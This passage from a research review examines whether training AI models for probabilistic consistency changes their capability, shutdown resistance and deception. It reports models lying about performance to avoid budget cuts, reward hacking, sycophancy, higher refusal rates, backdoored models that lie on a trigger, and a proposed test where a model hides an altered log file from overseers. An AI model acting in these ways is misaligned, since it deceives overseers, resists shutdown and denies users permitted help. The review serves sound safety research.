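| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how consistent models' values are, that consistency doesn't simply grow with scale, and that reasoning usually helps. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both settings. This is evidence against the claim that scale brings consistency, but three models from one family can't settle the question, especially since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

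The measure is also very strict about small dips but lenient about flat sequences. One changed answer out of twenty can make a sequence fail, and most sequences rose overall despite such dips. A flat sequence passes because it never falls, as when a model always prefers saving a child's life to a new library, however good the library is. That preference is sensible, but it provides little evidence of consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the flattest sequences. Reasoning made clear upward trends rarer in all six models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter sequences.

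Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least consistent on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom. This is plausible, but of the 100 events, only one concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom.

Ajayi and colleagues want more consistent values because people can't trust an agent whose choices in one situation reveal nothing about its choices in another. Someone who expects misaligned AI might welcome inconsistency, since an AI that keeps changing its aims will struggle to carry out a long plan. Whether it does protect people depends partly on how the AI goes wrong. The 2026 "Hot Mess" study separates the systematic part of AI errors, which is the same on every attempt, from the random part, which varies, and asks which part grows. For a numerical task,

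average squared error = (average error)² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 104 on one attempt and 116 on the next. Its average error is 10 and its variance is 36, so its mean squared error is 10² + 36 = 136, and randomness accounts for 26 per cent of it. If an improved model answers 99 and 111, the average error falls to 5 and the variance stays at 36, so randomness accounts for 59 per cent. A rising share of random error can therefore mean that systematic error is shrinking. Systematic error doesn't prove that a model has a harmful goal, since a badly adjusted scale also errs in the same direction every time.

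### Whether a competent agent needs complete preferences

Some AI safety researchers expect competent agents to develop consistent goals because inconsistent ones lead to avoidable losses. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the item it started with and three pennies less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It exploits inconsistent preferences as a Dutch book exploits inconsistent credences. Several results, called coherence theorems, supposedly show that an agent which avoids such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility.

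That conclusion also requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often don't seem to meet this condition. Someone torn between a career in medicine and one in music may still be torn if medicine offers £100 more a year. Philosophers call this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because the extra £100 would settle the choice for someone who was exactly indifferent.

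The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem shows that such gaps must leave an agent worse off. The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes complete preferences instead of proving that agents need them. A gap does create a risk, because the woman could swap medicine with the extra £100 for music, then swap music for medicine without the £100, although neither swap goes against her preferences. But she can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

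This rule protects her, but once she has turned down medicine with the £100, she will always choose music over medicine without the £100, as though she preferred music. An agent that follows the rule through a long series of choices may gradually come to act like one with complete preferences. Thornley's point therefore refutes the claim that competent agents must have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that their preferences will stay incomplete in practice.

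Whether preferential gaps last matters because some designers want to use them to keep AIs from resisting shutdown. Suppose a factory AI can make 3 parts if people shut it down at noon or 10 if they shut it down at six. Its designers want it to work hard without caring when the shutdown comes. Indifference can't achieve this, because if the AI is indifferent between 3 parts by noon and 10 by six, and prefers 11 by six to 10, it must also prefer 11 by six to 3 by noon. It then has a reason to prevent the noon shutdown whenever it could make 11 parts by six. With a preferential gap, it can lack a preference between 3 by noon and either 10 or 11 by six. It still prefers more parts to fewer for any given shutdown time, so it has a reason to work. It also has a reason not to spend resources on blocking the shutdown, since this would leave it with fewer parts whenever the shutdown came.

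Training for consistent preferences could remove this safeguard. Afriat's penalty is zero only if some complete utility function could explain the AI's choices, so training on it may lead an AI with incomplete preferences to act as if they were complete.

The experiments above can't easily detect gaps because they force the model to choose. When a model always answered "A" whatever the order of the options, Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference. This made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, which is some evidence for their interpretation, but a model with a gap might answer the same way. Slightly improving one option could distinguish the two cases, because it should settle the choice for an indifferent model but not for one with a gap. Ajayi and colleagues did improve their options, but they counted every fall in the sequence as inconsistency. Some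 of those falls may come from a model that has no preference between the two events and picks one arbitrarily.

### Training beliefs without training goals

In theory, developers could make an AI's credences consistent without changing its goals. De Finetti's theorem places no limits on what an agent values, so an AI with perfectly consistent credences could still have circular preferences. The experiments described in earlier sections, which trained models for consistency or calibration, didn't measure whether the models' preferences also became more consistent.

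The closest evidence comes from changing what models read before they decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same medical areas and models as the study of stated credences, and estimated how bad each model seemed to find a missed case, a false alarm and a refusal to decide. For example, if a model must choose between the two diagnoses and starts diagnosing illness at a credence of 0.2, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The researchers then counted how many of each model's decisions were best given its credences and these estimates. They also asked each model to state how bad it found each outcome.

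| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated | Decisions that fit its estimated costs | The same, with its own credence in the prompt | The same, with the correct probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

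The models described their own priorities badly, so an overseer who wants to know what an AI is trying to achieve can't rely on asking it. The third and fourth columns bear on whether beliefs and goals can change separately. Reminding a model of the credence it had stated gave it no new evidence about the patient, yet all four models then made choices that fitted a single set of costs more closely.

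The estimated costs changed too. If the correct probabilities had affected only the models' beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the improvement in decisions by keeping those costs fixed. But predictions made this way correlated negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the researchers also used the costs estimated from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. When given a probability, the models acted as if refusing to decide had become more costly relative to making a mistake.

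This is a warning that a change aimed at beliefs can also change goals, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers changed only the prompts and did not train any models, and the weight a model gives to false alarms in one task is very different from a lasting goal. Without the probability, some models refused to decide in almost every case, so it is hard to estimate how much weight they originally gave to false alarms. The fit may also have improved partly because the model used the same number that the researchers used to judge its decisions.

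Sun and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since training a model's reports changed its separate decisions much less than it changed the reports. But the difference shrank when the model could see the credence it had stated. Making an AI state its credences before it acts, so that overseers can check them, could therefore also change its choices.

Researchers could use Andrews's penalties to test whether training a model to have consistent beliefs also makes its preferences more consistent. They would train the model only to avoid Dutch books on factual claims, then compare its preferences before and after training, using shopping budgets, improved and worsened events, and choices about shutdown. If its preferences became more consistent, williawa's objection to conceptual reasoning would also apply to probabilistic consistency, because training that makes an AI's reports easier to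 trust would also help a misaligned AI pursue its goals.

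## Tests that separate a reasoning quality from general capability and deception

The most direct way to apply the separability test is to train a model on one quality and measure what else changed. Comparing models that are already released takes fewer resources. If the better calibrated ones are also better at everything else, calibration may not be separate from general capability.

### Comparing models that already exist

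Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a standard method in *Safetywashing*. (The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.) They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability, which is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if they are opposite.

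In the table, higher benchmark scores mean safer models, so a negative correlation means that more capable models were less safe.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
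| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and about half the safety benchmarks in the study mostly measure capability. More capable models scored higher on moral knowledge, but their answers were also more likely to match what users wanted to hear.

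For calibration, Ren and colleagues compared two measures with accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. Root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. For image-recognition models, the correlations were 98.5 and 15.2 per cent.

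The two measures differ because the Brier score has two parts. If c is a stated confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the square of the RMS calibration error, and the second depends on how often the model is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 0.97. It is overconfident by 7 points, yet its Brier score is 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095, which is much better. A company could therefore improve its score on a calibration benchmark based on the Brier score by building a larger model that answers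 more questions correctly.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare training methods on a single model, because accuracy then changes little. For comparisons across models, they recommend RMS calibration error. This does not measure whether the confidences are informative, so a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day would get a perfect score in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

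### What later comparisons found

The most capable models in *Safetywashing* included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from 2024 and far weaker than today's models. Newer studies support the method's main lesson, that researchers have to measure the link with capability instead of guessing it, but they also show that these measurements can be fragile.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and label them safe or unsafe. The benchmark's usual measure, the F1 score, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. Both scores were calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends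 on which score is used. F1 is also easy to game, because a program that calls every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Correlations between models' scores can also change with the number of models tested. Specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but at only 0.16 among twenty. Specificity and refusal of harmful tasks correlated at −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but at 0.02 among eighteen. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a reason to be cautious about the link between consistency and accuracy in forecasting, since Paleka and colleagues had only twelve to fifteen forecasters.

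Results from newer benchmarks also differ on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models better at following instructions were generally safer when using a computer for long tasks. These results are compatible because avoiding an accident in a long task takes skill that declining to do something dangerous may not require.

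A low correlation with capability doesn't show what a benchmark measures. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare benchmarks that were only weakly correlated with capability. Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) correlated strongly with one another, but many of the others hardly correlated at all, so there may be no single "safety" factor left once capability is removed.

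### Why correlations can't settle the matter

Comparisons of released models show which traits companies' current methods happen to produce together. Suppose that consistency training on its own makes a model a better liar, but the companies that use it most also train their models hardest against lying. The most consistent released models would then deceive people the least. A company that saw this and added only consistency training, expecting less deception, would instead make its model better at lying.

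A high correlation with general capability can also be misleading. Skill at Bayesian updating grows with model size, but targeted training might still improve it in a small model, as the RLCR reward did for calibration.

Ren and colleagues draw a different conclusion from high correlations. They argue that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve. This advice is sensible if scaling will improve the property soon enough. Supporters of work on conceptual reasoning want models to develop good judgement before dangerous capabilities, and a correlation across models doesn't show how much targeted work could change which comes first.

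Correlation with general capability would still matter for the benchmark WX has in mind, because developers may raise the score by scaling up even if an experiment shows that they can raise the quality by itself. Researchers could ask developers to compare only models of equal capability, but Ren and colleagues warn that people soon ignore such norms when a benchmark becomes popular. Ren and colleagues prefer measures that remove the effect of capability by design, as RMS calibration error does.

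### Training a model on beneficial traits

An intervention avoids the problem of companies changing many things at once. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, mentioned in the opening section. The researchers chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test them in twelve fields, from law to creative writing. In one conversation, a user can't find a trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant supposedly cited earlier, and asks about it. The marking scheme rewards the model for plainly retracting the claim and for not inventing another source.

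Five per cent of the trained model's reinforcement learning used these conversations, and the rest used OpenAI's usual mixture. A baseline model was trained on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power. Without this baseline, extra training of any kind could explain an improvement.

The trained model improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 outside tests. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of its 44 improvements and three of its losses were statistically significant. A second model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests the researchers checked, so the gains came from rewarding the traits, not just from training on conversations about difficult situations.

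The effects spread well beyond the training topics. Another version, trained only on health conversations, did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, improved from 0.136 to 0.400. Such cheating is called reward hacking. For example, a program might return the number that passes the test without computing it.

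Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On a selection of tests, the model trained on all fields refused 23.9 per cent of requests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which both models answered, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But on two tests directly related to deception, the models scored almost the same, with 0.551 and 0.549 for avoiding scheming, and 0.610 and 0.613 for avoiding deception in written reasoning. Refusing can be the right response to a request to scheme, but it is weaker evidence of honesty than a truthful answer.

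The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, which should be harder to tell apart from ordinary use. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

The improvements survived some attempts to undo them. A prompt telling the model to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests by 0.251, but the trained model's by only 0.119. The researchers also trained models directly on bad medical advice. A score for general misalignment fell by 0.36 in the comparison model and by 0.08 in the model trained on the traits. However, the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and the usual training might have made it just as resistant, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

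### Which of the traits are epistemic

Two of the fifteen traits are clearly about reasoning. Truthfulness means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports. Metacognitive transparency means making assumptions, uncertainty and corrections visible enough for a person to inspect. The trained model's scores on new conversations rose from 0.371 to 0.542 for truthfulness and from 0.323 to 0.467 for transparency. None of the fifteen is probabilistic consistency or Bayesian updating, and calibration appears only as part of careful wording.

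The researchers never trained either of the two epistemic traits alone, but a comparison of 13 existing OpenAI models gives some evidence about which traits matter for deception. Scores for metacognitive transparency correlated at 0.93 with a test of factual accuracy, but careful planning around risks was the best predictor of scores on DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, at 0.91. This evidence is weak because there are so few models and so many possible pairs of traits and tests. Training one model on the two epistemic traits and another on the remaining thirteen would be much more informative.

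The separability test also requires general capability to stay the same, but capability scores rose. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 71.5 to 76.2 per cent, and success on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose from 23.4 to 30.5 per cent. These gains are good news for OpenAI, since they suggest that training for better behaviour needn't make a product less useful, but they are a drawback for someone who wants to improve honesty without speeding up AI research. Perhaps rewarding careful answers helps with any hard question. The gains could also be due to chance, because the error estimates cover differences between test questions but not between training runs.

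### Training for the same answer to the same question

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a more targeted intervention, training models to ignore parts of a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a model that answers 4 to "What is 2 + 2?" should still answer 4 if a user adds "I like the answer 5, but what do you think?"

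In one version of the training, researchers record the model's answer to the plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the user's opinion, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Another version trains the model to produce the same activations at the end of the longer prompt as it does on the plain one. In a preliminary experiment on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, just copying the activations from the plain prompt into the longer one raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49 to 86 per cent.

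Both training methods reduced sycophancy in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The word-based version didn't reduce accuracy on MMLU, and raised it slightly on two of the models. This is some evidence that sycophancy can be separated from general capability, though MMLU is only one benchmark.

The jailbreak results showed a clearer trade-off. Training on words reduced the success of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Across the tests, it answered 75.5 per cent of these requests, while the version trained on activations answered 88.3 per cent but stopped far fewer attacks.

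This kind of consistency is much narrower than obeying the probability axioms. It resembles the rule that rewording a claim shouldn't change its probability, and training for it might have helped with the remarks about coffee that made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. But a model could pass every test of this kind of consistency and still give "A and B" a higher probability than A. The training also preserves the model's answer to the plain question, so a model that already lied there would learn to stick to the lie. Irpan and colleagues warn that the training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by training only on prompts where the original behaviour was safe.

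### The missing measurement of deception

No published study seems to have trained a language model for calibration and then measured whether it deceives people more or less. The consistency-training experiments described in this reference didn't measure deception either. Reports of improved "honesty" may not be about deception. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, calls a model honest if its confidence matches its ability to answer correctly. A model can meet that definition on quiz questions and still lie about what it did to a file.

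The closest evidence concerns the confidence of models that are already deceiving. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). Telling Qwen3-32B to give a false answer lowered its reported belief by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its commitment by less. In a separate comparison of deceptive answers, people said 78 per cent of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

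Overseers could use low reported belief as a warning sign of deception, but its reliability depends on how the model came to deceive. When researchers asked for falsehoods, the model reported lower belief in the deceptive answer than in the non-deceptive one in 99 per cent of pairs, in the best case. The figure was 89 per cent when the model deceived without being told to. But some models that other researchers had secretly trained to give false answers, for instance whenever a message contained a woman's name, reported high belief in those answers.

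Calibration training such as RLCR rewards a model for reporting low confidence in a wrong answer, which should keep this sign visible. Training for consistency might instead hide the sign by teaching a deceptive model to make its stated belief fit its lie. Asad and colleagues didn't train for either quality, so their results can't show which effect to expect.

### Willingness and skill

WX's question covers both willingness to deceive and skill at deceiving, which need different tests. To measure willingness, researchers put a model in a situation where lying would benefit it, without telling it to lie. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a good example, in which a model can exaggerate its performance before a decision about its budget. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 lied more often as the amount of money rose, and at least one of them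 was far more willing to lie to avoid a cut than to win an increase. Measuring deception at only one level of temptation would miss these differences.

A model's willingness to deceive is hard to measure if the model knows it is being tested. *Stated values, revealed habits* points out that recognising an ethical dilemma as a test can change how one behaves, whereas recognising a mathematics problem as a test doesn't help anyone solve it. If better updating helps a model notice that it is in a test, its measured willingness to deceive will fall even if it would deceive people just as often elsewhere.

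An honest model that refuses to lie will look like one that lies badly, so to measure skill at deception, researchers should first instruct the model to deceive and briefly reward it for succeeding. OpenAI's study didn't do this. It did find that a second AI, reading the trained model's reasoning, could spot misbehaviour at least as well as before the training. On the scheming test, a score that combines catching misbehaviour with avoiding false alarms rose from 0.740 to 0.907. This is some evidence that the training hadn't taught the model to hide its intentions, but it doesn't show how well the model could hide them if it tried.

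### An experiment that would answer WX's question

To test whether training for probabilistic consistency affects deception, researchers could start with ten copies of one model that is capable of deceiving people. They would train five copies on factual questions, using a Brier score on the known answers and a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They would train the other five on the same questions for the same length of time, but with only the Brier score. Dragonevskiy's experiments compared models in a similar way. Each group needs several copies because two runs of the same training can turn out differently.

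The researchers would then measure four things:

- consistency, by the bettor's guaranteed profit on kinds of questions that weren't in the training, such as the hand-checked ACCoRD items
- general capability, by a score from many unrelated benchmarks, including coding and hacking
- willingness to deceive, by how often the model lies at several levels of temptation, using situations drawn from real use where possible
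- skill at deceiving, by how many of its lies an overseer misses.

The skill test should include cross-examination. For example, the model might have to hide that it altered a log file while an overseer questions several separate copies of it and then decides whether to open the file. Conflicting answers would normally expose the lie, so this is where consistency training is most likely to make a model more dangerous.

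All the numbers in the table are invented to show some possible results. Each row after the first gives the averages for the five copies trained for consistency.

| Result | Bettor's profit per unit staked | General capability | Lies when lying pays | Lies the overseer misses | Passes the separability test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control copies | 0.10 | 60 | 20% | 30% | |
| Only consistency improves | 0.03 | 60 | 20% | 30% | Yes |
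| Capability improves too | 0.03 | 66 | 20% | 30% | No |
| Less willing, more skilful | 0.03 | 60 | 12% | 45% | No |
| Less willing, equally skilful | 0.03 | 60 | 12% | 30% | No, but the change is welcome |
| Training hardly works | 0.09 | 60 | 20% | 30% | Can't tell |

One deception score isn't enough for a model that becomes less willing to lie but more skilful at it. If the rates of willingness and success multiply, the control copies get away with 6 lies in every 100 opportunities (0.20 × 0.30), and the models trained for consistency get away with 5.4 (0.12 × 0.45). A researcher who counted only successful lies would conclude that the training had made the model slightly safer. But if later training or a stronger temptation brought its willingness back to 20 per cent, it would get away with 9 lies in every 100 opportunities.

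It takes a lot of data to show that nothing changed. Suppose two kinds of model each lie in 20 per cent of 100 test situations. The true difference between them could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 situations each, this margin is about 3.5 points, and with 10,000 it is about 1.1. Variation between training runs widens these margins. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a change they would tolerate, and run enough tests to rule out anything larger.

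WX asked to what extent consistency affects deception. To measure this, the researchers could train some copies for longer than others and plot the results. If the bettor's profit falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and then to 0.03, while the share of lies the overseer misses rises from 30 to 34 and then to 37 per cent, the overseer misses about one percentage point more lies for each 0.01 reduction in profit. A developer could then judge whether the extra consistency was worth the extra missed lies.

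An ordinary model may have no hidden goal worth lying for, so the researchers should repeat the experiment on a model they have trained to have one. This would also provide evidence for the asymmetry test. Suppose consistency training helps overseers catch 8 more of the ordinary model's mistakes per 100 tasks, but makes them miss 3 more of the other model's lies per 100 tasks. If both kinds of model are equally likely, the training is worthwhile only if a missed lie does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a missed mistake.
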